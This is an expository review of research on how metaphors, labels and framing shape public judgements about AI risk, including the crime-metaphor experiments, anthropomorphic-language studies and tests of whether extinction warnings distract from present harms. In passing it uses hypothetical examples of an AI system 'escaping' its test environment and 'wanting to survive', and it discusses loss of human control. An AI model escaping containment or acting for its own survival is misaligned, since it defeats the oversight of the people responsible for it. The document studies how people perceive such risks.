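# How metaphors and framing affect the debate about AI risk

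## What metaphors and frames are, and how they could change a judgement

People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about facts, such as how capable the systems are and how well their makers control them, and about how to describe them. Some call a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, a parrot, and others an alien mind. Some hear a warning about human extinction as a forecast, and others as a sales pitch. Researchers in linguistics, political science and psychology have long studied how such choices affect opinion on war, welfare or disease, and many have begun to study their effect on opinion about AI since chatbots became popular at the end of 2022.

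In class actions over copyright, plaintiffs described Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which produce pictures from written requests, as "sophisticated collage tools". Some who disagreed compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A reader would most likely conclude from the collage comparison that the companies cut up other people's pictures and owe them money, and from the inspector comparison that someone studied the pictures closely and took nothing. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which Matthijs Maas wrote in 2023, records both and notes that if the inspector is the more accurate comparison, copyright law either does not govern the training of these models or permits it as fair use.

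The two descriptions differ in more than wording. The plaintiffs also claimed that the models store compressed copies of their training pictures, which their critics denied. That is a factual claim about what a file contains, whatever anyone calls the program. A reader who changes sides may be responding to the comparison or to the claim about storage that came with it.

### Metaphor, analogy, frame and label

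A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that some features of the familiar thing carry over to the new one. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980, reissued 2003) that metaphor is primarily a matter of thought and only secondarily of language. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers talk about attacking a position, defending a claim, and winning or losing, and they also argue as if they were fighting. Because the metaphor emphasizes the fighting, in the heat of an argument they forget that their opponent is also cooperating, by giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding.

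An analogy is an explicit comparison between two cases, often with the argument that what held in one will hold in the other. Somebody who proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency is using an analogy. Maas treats metaphor and analogy as more or less interchangeable, because cognitive science suggests that people process them in similar ways. The distinction is still useful in practice, because listeners can examine the reason an analogy gives (though they may mistake it for evidence), but they may not notice that a metaphor is making a comparison.

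A frame is broader than either and needs no comparison. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing, in terms that much later work has used, as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a certain view of the problem. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news reports of the Cold War did all four when they presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. The same list applies to AI. Calling machine-written text "pollution" is enough to define the problem as a spoiled common resource, name whoever releases the text as the cause, blame them, and hint at limits on emissions as the remedy.

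A label is the name a speaker gives to a thing. For example, a speaker can say "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and "frontier model" or "large language model". A label can contain a whole frame. Entman gives the example of "affirmative action", which he takes from the sociologist William Gamson. He also warns that once a loaded term is widely accepted, a speaker who replaces it with a better one risks losing credibility or not being understood.

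Scholars disagree about what "frame" means. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, traces one rival meaning to the linguist Charles Fillmore, for whom a frame is the background knowledge that a word calls up. Understanding "buy", for example, requires understanding "sell", "cost" and "spend". In the tradition of Lakoff and Johnson, a frame is a mapping from a concrete thing to an abstract one. Stone objects that researchers use experimental results about one kind of frame to support claims about another. From here on, this report uses "frame" in Entman's sense.

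### Different words or different reasons

Entman cites two survey findings as examples of framing, and they turn out to be quite unlike each other.

In the older experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also saves 200 on average. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 22 percent chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as losing 400, so both groups faced the same choice, but the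 share choosing the certain option differed by 50 percentage points.

In the other finding, from Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, a majority of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties. A majority also supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Here the pollsters gave respondents a different consideration each time.

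The disease problem shows a wording effect, a change in judgement caused by different words for the same content. The AIDS questions show a content effect, a change caused by different facts, arguments or topics. Much of the literature calls both "framing", which is a serious confusion for the debate about AI risk. A content effect is not a problem in itself, because people ought to change their minds when they learn a relevant fact. But if they change their minds because of the wording alone, either the old judgement or the new one had little to do with the evidence.

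### The comparisons in use

Maas collected 55 comparisons that experts, policymakers and the public have used for AI, and sorted them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what side effects it has. An example from each group shows how much the policies they suggest differ.

Among the terms for what AI is, "product" suggests business as usual, with procurement rules, product safety law and the ordinary regulation of software companies. Maas points out that product law may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like consumer harms. Among the terms for how AI works, "stochastic parrot" (a program that strings words together by probability, without understanding) draws attention to bias, mimicry and fundamental limits. A legislator who thinks of AI this way will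 want rules on biased output and will see little reason to prepare for machines that outperform their makers. Among the terms for how people relate to AI, "frontier" suggests novelty, danger and opportunity in a territory with little organised oversight. It therefore suggests either special rules for the most capable models or freedom to explore. Among the terms for how AI is used, the comparison with nuclear weapons presents AI as a strategic asset, so the natural policies are for states to keep up with their rivals and stop others from getting it. Among the terms for AI's side-effects, Maas lists AI as a driver of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Anyone who accepts this description has to ask whether to pause or halt work on advanced systems.

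Two more of the 55, both in the group on what AI is, can affect how people receive a warning. One is "trick", or hype, which holds that AI's potential is exaggerated and that talk of it is a smokescreen that distracts from social problems. The other is "god-like AI", a force beyond human understanding or control. A listener who already thinks of AI as a trick can dismiss a claim about its risks without weighing the evidence, which this report calls rejection. A listener who thinks of AI as god-like may be frightened, but may also want that power on their side. This report uses celebration to mean welcoming the power that a risk claim describes while setting the risk aside.

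Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent academic work, also shows a wide range of metaphors. It reports a scale by Oster, McCaleb and Mishra that runs from tool through system, organism, human and superhuman to myth. Comparisons closer to the mythical end attribute more agency to the machine. Some are anthropomorphic, meaning that they attribute human capacities such as thinking or wanting to a machine. Apparently neutral definitions can also act as frames. Maas cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions while policymakers tend to define it by human-like performance, which may turn policy towards future threats.

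Maas gives cases which suggest that the choice of metaphor can change what governments do. The US military spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict after land, sea, air and space, and its part in cybersecurity grew until it had a Cyber Command. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A court that sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine might extend that protection to it, whereas a court that sees it as a producer of content would leave its maker liable for what it produces. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* says that whether many AI products have a commercial future may depend on that choice. The legal cases are persuasive because courts do reason by analogy, and do so openly in their written opinions. The military case is weaker, because we cannot know whether the military's role would have grown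 without the word, and the military may have adopted the word because it already wanted a larger role.

Maas's remark that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose, also needs a qualification. A metaphor can contain false factual claims, even if the comparison as a whole is neither true nor false. Maas later warns that analogies mislead when they allege characteristics that do not exist. The collage tool metaphor may do this, if its critics are right about the stored copies.

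### Five ways a word could work

A list of comparisons cannot show whether or how any of them changes people's minds. Five explanations of how they might do so have very unequal support, and they lead to different predictions about who will react and in which direction.

Lakoff and Johnson think a metaphor can change a judgement because it carries over features of the familiar case. When President Carter called the energy crisis the moral equivalent of war, the phrase brought in the ideas of an enemy, a chain of command, sacrifices and a threat to survival. In their reading, this made some policies seem justified and drew attention away from others, such as the "soft path" of small renewable sources that the energy analyst Amory Lovins was proposing at the time. AI safety has similar metaphors, such as "guardrails", which come from roads, where one normally keeps driving. Making Science Public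 quotes Jack Stilgoe's reply to a headline that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. He asked whether we should take a different path if this one is dangerous.

If this account is right, people who read the same facts under different comparisons should each favour the usual response to the familiar case, but only on questions the comparison bears on. People who read a report about an AI "race" should care more about speed than people who read the same report without the word, but their opinion of chatbots in schools should not change. If both groups give the same answers about speed, the account fails for that metaphor. Whether people reject or celebrate AI should depend on the metaphor, with a parrot leading to rejection and a magic key to celebration. The original evidence is thin support for an effect on judgement, since Lakoff and Johnson worked mainly from collections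 of English expressions, which show how people talk. Stone notes that later linguists, including Raymond Gibbs and Gerard Steen, asked for experiments.

Entman explains framing by prominence, which requires no familiar case. A writer can make a piece of information prominent by placing it first, repeating it or tying it to a well-known symbol, and readers then notice it, remember it and judge by it. Omissions matter as much, because most people will not supply the missing side themselves. Prominence also depends on the reader's existing beliefs, so someone may notice a single obscure mention that fits them and miss an idea stressed throughout that does not. If Entman is right, the effect should shrink when the neglected aspect appears beside the prominent one, and it should be small among people with firm views. Prominence is the wrong explanation if a one-sided text moves committed people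 as much as undecided ones, and adding the other side makes no difference. The direction of the effect again depends on which aspect the text stresses, so dwelling on capability invites celebration and dwelling on past false alarms invites rejection.

The idea that people avoid thoughts of death applies more specifically to extinction. Terror management theory, which psychologists developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, holds that awareness of death would cause crippling terror if people had no defence against it. According to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, the theory proposes that people are protected by a shared cultural worldview and by the self-esteem that comes from living up to it. It also proposes that their defence depends on whether they are thinking about death at the time. While they are, they suppress the thought or deny that they are vulnerable,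 like somebody who switches off a news report about COVID-19 deaths. After the thought has left awareness, they defend their worldview instead.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the immediate defence will make readers reject "everyone you know would die" more readily than "the human species would come to an end", although both describe the same event. The effect of the delayed defence is harder to predict. A reader whose worldview centres on technical progress might become more attached to progress after thinking about extinction, which would look like celebration, but this is an inference that the theory does not require.

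Most of the experiments concern the delayed defence. *Perceived Mortality and Perceived Morality* describes the usual procedure, in which one group writes about what happens to the body after death and a control group writes about something like painful dental treatment. After a pause, participants might rate an essay that praises or criticises their country. A vast number of studies reported that reminders of death made participants defend their own culture more strongly. However, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated one such experiment with 128 volunteers and found no evidence of the effect, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, reported a set of failed replications. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results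 on a related question, whether a death reminder makes people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations. Once they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish successes and of researchers to pick favourable analyses, the estimates fell to between −0.36 and 0.15, a range that includes zero. These failures do not bear on the immediate defence, which is the half of the theory that matters most for a reader who has just seen a warning, but they do make it unwise to treat the theory as settled.

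Listeners may also judge the speaker instead of the claim. *psychology of x risk*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, lists how people explain away scientists' warnings of extinction: the scientists are paid by big tech, belong to a cult or a conspiracy, or want attention or power. PauseAI says people reach for these explanations because the warnings conflict with comfortable beliefs, such as the belief that smart people are in charge and will make sure everything turns out well. The list comes from an interested party and is not experimental evidence. PauseAI also passes quickly over the possibility that the suspicion is sometimes reasonable, even though some people who issue warnings sell AI.

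Readers who doubt a speaker's motives should be more likely to reject the message, which can be tested in two ways. More readers should reject the same sentence when it comes from someone who owns shares in an AI company than when it comes from someone who doesn't. If wording also matters, promotional language ("the most powerful technology in history") should arouse more suspicion than flat language from the same speaker. If readers dismissed both versions equally often, the problem would be the speaker, and changing the wording would not fix it.

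Of the five explanations, only admiration for the power described directly predicts celebration. The literature supports it indirectly. Lakoff and Johnson observe that English describes control ("on top of the situation") and high status as up, and describes good as up too. The word "superintelligence", which refers to a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task, also implies height, because *super* is Latin for "above". Making Science Public cites a paper by Lupetti and Murray-Rust, who argue that the opacity and complexity of AI products give them a "magical aura", which designers can strengthen or weaken.

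There are good reasons to doubt this. Lakoff and Johnson note that up does not always mean good, since inflation and the crime rate also go up. The literature on AI metaphors also links the grandest ones, the overlord and the sorcerer, with anxiety about control. Some survey work comes closer to the question but doesn't settle it. Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative American sample over twelve months. They found that the warmth and competence in people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI and their use of it, beyond what demographics could explain. But these people chose their own metaphors, so those who already trusted AI may have picked more favourable ones.

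To test the admiration explanation properly, researchers would give some readers the word "superintelligence" and others a plain description of the same ability. The explanation survives if readers who see the word are more eager for somebody to build such a system, but rate it as no less dangerous. It fails if the word only makes readers more afraid.

### What a fair test needs

All these predictions call for the same basic experiment, in which groups of people read the same content in different words and researchers measure their judgements. Researchers must assign people to the groups at random. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that any difference between the groups' answers then comes from the difference in what they read, plus some random noise.

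The hardest part is giving both groups "the same content". Suppose half the readers learn that an AI system "escaped" its test environment and half that it "made a connection outside" its test environment. The experimenter means the same event by both, but readers who see "escaped" may infer that the system wanted to get out, that somebody tried to hold it, or that it is still at large. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem with a foreign policy example. When a survey called a country "a democracy", respondents also changed their beliefs about where it was, since many democracies are in Europe. Their inference was sensible, because a label is evidence about whatever usually goes with it.

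The point can be put in symbols, adapted from theirs. Let Z be the wording a reader receives (0 or 1), Y the reader's judgement, and B what the reader believes about facts that the text leaves open. Random assignment yields the average effect of the wording,

E[Y(Z=1) − Y(Z=0)].

To credit that effect to the words alone, the experimenter also needs

B(Z=1) = B(Z=0)

for every reader, which Dafoe and colleagues call information equivalence. Where it fails, a content effect has crept in through the reader's own inferences. Only 14 percent of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of the problem.

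Dafoe and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating the background facts worked for those facts and others closely tied to them, but not for the rest. It also helps to ask readers afterwards about matters the wording should not affect, such as whether anybody was hurt, and check whether the groups' answers differ. Anyone who wants to know whether words move people apart from the evidence has to separate the effect of the wording itself from the effect of the inferences readers draw from it. An editor who only wants to know what will happen if the headline contains "escaped" can use the total effect.

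An experimenter who asks only how worried people are can't distinguish those who think the danger is invented from those who think the machine is magnificent, because both may answer "not very". The experimenter needs separate questions about whether the claim is credible, how severe the danger is, whether the speaker is honest, and whether anyone should build the system.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some of their more than 12,000 participants the experimenter's intent, and the results did not change. This weakens the common objection that participants in such studies guess what the researcher hopes for and oblige. The artificial setting is a bigger worry. In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, Barabas and Jerit (2010) compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects.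 In the surveys, information raised knowledge and changed attitudes. The two real announcements had no discernible effect except among people whom the news had reached. A survey ensures that every participant reads the wording, but a headline reaches only some people, so the effect measured in a survey is probably closer to the largest effect the wording can have than to its usual effect.

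## Experiments that change the words and keep the content

In one of the best-known experiments on metaphor, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and, further down, "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same for both groups and was mostly figures, such as a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

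To see what each metaphor should suggest, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach people better hygiene. The students' answers about crime showed a similar difference. Enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, was proposed by 74 percent of those who read that crime was a beast and 56 percent of those who read that it was a virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as reducing poverty or improving schools.

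Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four online experiments to find out where the 18-point difference came from. When the two versions differed only in the word "beast" or "virus" in the opening sentence, the gap was still 17 points. When people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, the gap disappeared, so having the word in mind was not enough. The metaphor also affected which of four topics people chose to investigate, with 40 percent of beast readers choosing the police or the prisons, against 22 percent of virus readers. But the metaphor had no effect when the sentence containing it came last instead of first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what follows. For example, the report participants read said that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which could suggest fences to someone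 thinking of a beast and immunity to someone thinking of a virus.

Lakoff and Johnson's account predicts this kind of result. The reported gap between the metaphors, 18 to 22 points in two of the online experiments, was about twice the gap between Republicans and other Americans. Only 3 percent of the students picked out the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most picked the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up by the same two researchers, reported that the metaphor moved even people who could not remember it. If that is right, people's own accounts are a poor guide to whether a word swayed them.

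### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers did not find the effect in any of the four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They used the 2013 version of the task, in which readers choose among five measures: street patrols, longer sentences, school reform, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch. They added a control group that read that crime was a "problem", and gave some readers a text without its other metaphors, such as the city being "in good shape". In two of the experiments, they also had people rank the measures before reading anything.

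Reading about crime raised average support for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one, but the rise did not depend on what the text called crime. Three of the experiments had only about 250 people each, which gave them little better than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The last experiment had 1,026 people, enough for about a four-in-five chance. In that experiment, 53 percent of people whose text called crime a beast put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 percent of those who read "virus" and 56 percent of those who read "problem".

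Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch, had changed. In 2011, people had rated it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, at 59 on a scale where 100 is pure enforcement. In 2014, a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and reanalysed the largest of the failed experiments, along with a new one of their own with 526 readers. With that change, beast readers in both experiments were about 5 percentage points more likely than virus readers to choose enforcement. They then ran another experiment with 521 readers and only two options, patrols or school reform. Among beast readers, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of virus readers.

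Support for the theory depends heavily on the recoding. Under the old coding, virus readers in the combined data favoured enforcement more than beast readers did, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Neighbourhood watch was chosen by 32 percent of virus readers and 20 percent of beast readers, but that difference supports the theory only if neighbourhood watch counts as a reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had independent ratings to justify the change. However, they also say that they discovered the pattern in Steen and colleagues' data and followed it up with their own studies, and an explanation found this way deserves less confidence than one predicted in advance.

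The experiment with two options avoids the problem and is the best evidence that some effect exists, though the support is modest. Its p-value was 0.039, which means that a gap at least that large would turn up about four times in a hundred if the words made no difference. The effect is also much smaller than it first seemed. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in the same experiment, and the gap between metaphors was about a third of that, down from about twice the party gap earlier.

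Thibodeau and Boroditsky make a fair objection to using a plain word as the control for a metaphor. The plain word is also less alarming, and readers may respond to that difference instead. When 248 people rated how severe each description made crime seem, on a scale of 0 to 100, "problem" scored 58, "beast" 80 and "virus" 78. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors for severity, but people found it a much more ordinary phrase. Comparisons of loaded and neutral language about AI will have the same difficulty.

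Most researchers who have pooled experiments on metaphor have found small effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) reports a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and attitude change, which is about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. For studies from 2001 to 2015, the correlation is 0.09.

The experiments on political topics are the most relevant to arguments over AI. Across 91 of them from 2000 to 2017, texts with a metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations further than texts without one. The average was 0.04 where researchers changed only particular expressions, and 0.22 where they changed the whole angle of a text, for instance by reporting an election as a contest of tactics. The 0.04 figure is closer to a pure wording effect. The 0.22 figure probably includes content effects, since an article about tactics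 gives readers different information from one about policies.

That average combines effects of very different sizes. Changing only the wording moved beliefs, such as who is to blame or how big a threat is, by 0.27 standard deviations, but moved attitudes, such as support for a policy, by only 0.03. Only 16 studies measured beliefs, so the 0.27 is uncertain. Still, a metaphor might make AI seem more dangerous without changing what people want done about it. The experiments may also understate the effect of the harshest metaphors. According to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, the metaphors that scholars of political language study are typically more negative and extreme than the ones experimenters test.

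### Machines that "think"

Critics of writing about AI worry less about obvious metaphors, like "beast" for crime, than about everyday verbs, as when a journalist writes that a model "thinks" or "decides". They argue that such language leads people to overestimate what the systems can do, trust them too much or fear them for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that these arguments mostly assume that readers judge AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, and they set out to test that assumption.

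Between January and May 2026, the researchers used Prolific, an online panel, to recruit people in the United States whose main language was English. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. A short comprehension test followed each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right, which left 815 of 900 people.

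The articles were neutral explainers about AI. Some readers got articles about large language models, and others got ones about recommendation systems, the programs that choose what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer. The researchers edited each set into two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". That made four groups of 162 to 191 people. A fifth group of 97 read unedited articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

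The questions covered the main public arguments. Participants read about accidents involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. They also said whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would match or replace doctors and teachers, how far testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The questions produced 13 outcomes, one of which was an average of six others.

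To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers took the change in each group's average answer and subtracted one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, human terms) − (after − before, plain terms).

The subtraction removes whatever happened to both groups, such as boredom or a second set of questions that people found easier to agree with.

An ordinary significance test would not have been much help here. If it finds nothing, there may be no effect, or there may have been too few participants to detect one. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can tell these cases apart. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

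BF₀₁ = P(results | no effect) ÷ P(results | some effect).

A value of 4 means the results were four times as probable if the wording had no effect as they would be if it had one. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 80 percent. By a common convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, a value below one third is moderate evidence for an effect, and anything in between is inconclusive. BF₁₀ is the inverse of this ratio.

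The calculation requires an assumption about how large any effect would be. Assuming a large effect makes it easier to conclude that there is none, because results near zero fit that assumption badly. The results changed little when the researchers assumed an effect half as large or 50% larger. A small enough effect would still be hard to distinguish from zero.

For the two technologies combined, there was evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive. Evidence of no effect is stronger than a failure to find an effect, and it counts against the claim that a single exposure to language describing AI in human terms noticeably changes what people think of AI.

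The result is less clear for individual technologies. The table leaves out the six individual questions about work and adds the group that read the warning.

| Outcome | Human terms, language models | Human terms, recommendation systems | Warning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | No change |
| Developer's responsibility | No effect | No effect | No change |
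| AI system's responsibility | Inconclusive | No effect | Inconclusive |
| Loss of human control | Inconclusive | No effect | Inconclusive |
| Replacement of workers (average) | No effect | No effect | No change |
| Value of safety testing | No effect | No effect | Less confidence |
| Effect on society | No effect | No effect | More negative |

Loss of control is the outcome closest to the debate about existential risk, but the test was inconclusive on it for language models. The pooled result on that question gives equal weight to recommendation systems, which few people expect to escape human control. So the experiment provides good evidence that words like "think" do not change people's overall view of AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they affect the fear of losing control of it. For language models, there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers' competence,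 but one weak result among 13 is not surprising.

The editing raises a problem of information equivalence. In the human version, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy and watch, whereas in the plain version companies use the systems to do so. The plain version therefore names an actor that the human version leaves out at that point, and a reader might reasonably blame the company more. This edit should have been the most likely to change the ranking of developers, but there was moderate evidence that it did not.

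Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, so the researchers could see whether they picked up the language. For language models, there was strong evidence (BF₀₁ of about 18) that the two versions did not differ in their effect on participants' language. People used more human terms after the warning, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, although it is below the usual threshold of 3.

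Two earlier experiments on AI products had similar results. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, Inie and colleagues (2024) found that anthropomorphic descriptions did not affect people's trust in an AI system, and Dorsch and Deroy (2025) found no overall effect on people's judgements of AI products. Both studies suggest that the effect may vary with the technology, the wording and the judgement people are asked to make.

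### Does substance matter more than style?

Hou and colleagues included the warning to check that one sitting could change readers' views, and it evidently could. Readers of the warning came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (about 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, so even a small change can produce a large one if it is consistent. Given these results and the weak ones for wording, the researchers suggest that readers may respond more to what a text says than to how it says it.

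This is plausible, and it fits the crime experiments, where reading the report influenced people more than the metaphor did. But the comparison is unfair because the two tests differ in design. For the warning, the researchers tested only whether 97 people's answers had changed between the two surveys. They did not subtract the change in a comparison group, so the result also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the surveys.

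People answered different questions about safety testing, responsibility and loss of control before and after reading the articles, and everybody got them in the same order. If the later questions about testing led to more doubtful answers, confidence would have fallen even without a warning. The result on society is more secure because it came from a single question about whether AI's impact is positive or negative. The researchers could have subtracted the change in the groups that read neutral articles, which would have made the comparison between the warning and the wording fairer.

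The warning also differed in style. It came from different articles with a different subject and a definite point of view, and the researchers did not edit the language. One excerpt has the "clock ticking" and compares AI with nuclear weapons. The warning's effect could therefore come from its arguments, its alarming tone or both, and the design cannot separate them. A better test would take one warning and one neutral explainer, write two versions of each, one in plain terms and one in human terms, and randomly assign readers to the four texts. It would show how much the warning adds, how much the wording adds, and whether phrases like "the system wants to survive" have a different effect in a warning than in a neutral explainer.

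There was also no clear evidence that the warning changed people's views on loss of control, even though it was about catastrophic risk. Perhaps 97 people were too few, or the change of questions hid a shift. A warning may also make people think worse of AI in general without making them more convinced of the particular danger. Experiments that vary the arguments in a message are better suited to finding out.

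### What one reading session leaves open

Outside experiments, people usually meet a metaphor many times, as when they hear for years that models "think" and "hallucinate". Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have a larger effect than one session, and that even a small shift could matter across a very large audience. The crime experiments suggest how an effect might build up, since the metaphor also changed what people wanted to find out next, and someone who keeps looking up police numbers will keep finding reasons to think about police. However, participants in those experiments didn't go on to look up the information.

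The experiment could also miss an effect that past exposure had already produced. By 2026 most American adults had probably seen or heard chatbots described in human terms many times, and half an hour with a carefully edited article would not undo that. If years of such language had already changed people's views, both groups would start with the same altered views and the experiment would still find little difference between them.

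These experiments tested words that describe the thing under discussion, such as "beast", "virus" and "think", but not labels for the people who worry about it, such as "doomer". A listener might infer from such a label whose side the speaker is on before hearing any argument, and this could affect willingness to listen more than a verb does. Hou and colleagues also did not ask the separate questions needed to distinguish rejection from celebration, so their results cannot directly show whether a word causes either.

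The participants were also members of the public. An AI researcher who knows how a language model works may take "it thinks" as shorthand and draw no conclusion from it. Officials may be more affected by wording than the public, because laws need definitions, and a phrase that barely changes survey answers can decide which systems a rule covers. Testing this would require experiments with the people who draft and apply such rules.

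## Experiments that change the message

Many critics of extinction warnings would object to them however they were worded. They complain that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, fake pornographic images and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes a similar complaint from a *Washington Post* article, that people who worry about extinction obsess over one catastrophe and ignore many others.

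There is a reasonable case for this distraction claim. Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited time, so an article or hearing about runaway machines may replace one about hiring software. Researchers have documented the present harms, while extinction is a forecast. Some critics add that technology companies would rather discuss that forecast than what their products do now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from dealing with present harms, in part by increasing hype about AI and investment in it. It then questions the steps of this argument. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

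### Extinction headlines and present harms

One part of the claim is easy to test: that people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

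Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style. Hou and colleagues did not control the style of the warning in their experiment this way.

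The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks rose by 0.28 in February and 0.25 in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so the p-values in brackets are adjusted.

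| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

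Six of the seven estimates are rises, but only the February rise is clearly distinguishable from zero after the adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in June, although the June experiment was not an exact repeat. It included no Britons, and participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in May rated only one statement about each kind.

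The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 for the June result on impact implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small fall remains possible. The article's title is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

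She was less careful on social media, where she wrote that people prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the finding, called the phrase totally inappropriate. It also concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far in the other direction.

Participants rated extinction risk and immediate risks separately, so they could raise both ratings, whereas a person with ten hours a week for campaigning has to divide that time. A harder test would ask people to split a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings and petition signatures in some of the experiments, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. The control group also read nothing, whereas a newspaper story about extinction takes the place of another story. For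 critics who worry about lost coverage, the right comparison is between people who read about extinction and people who read about immediate risks.

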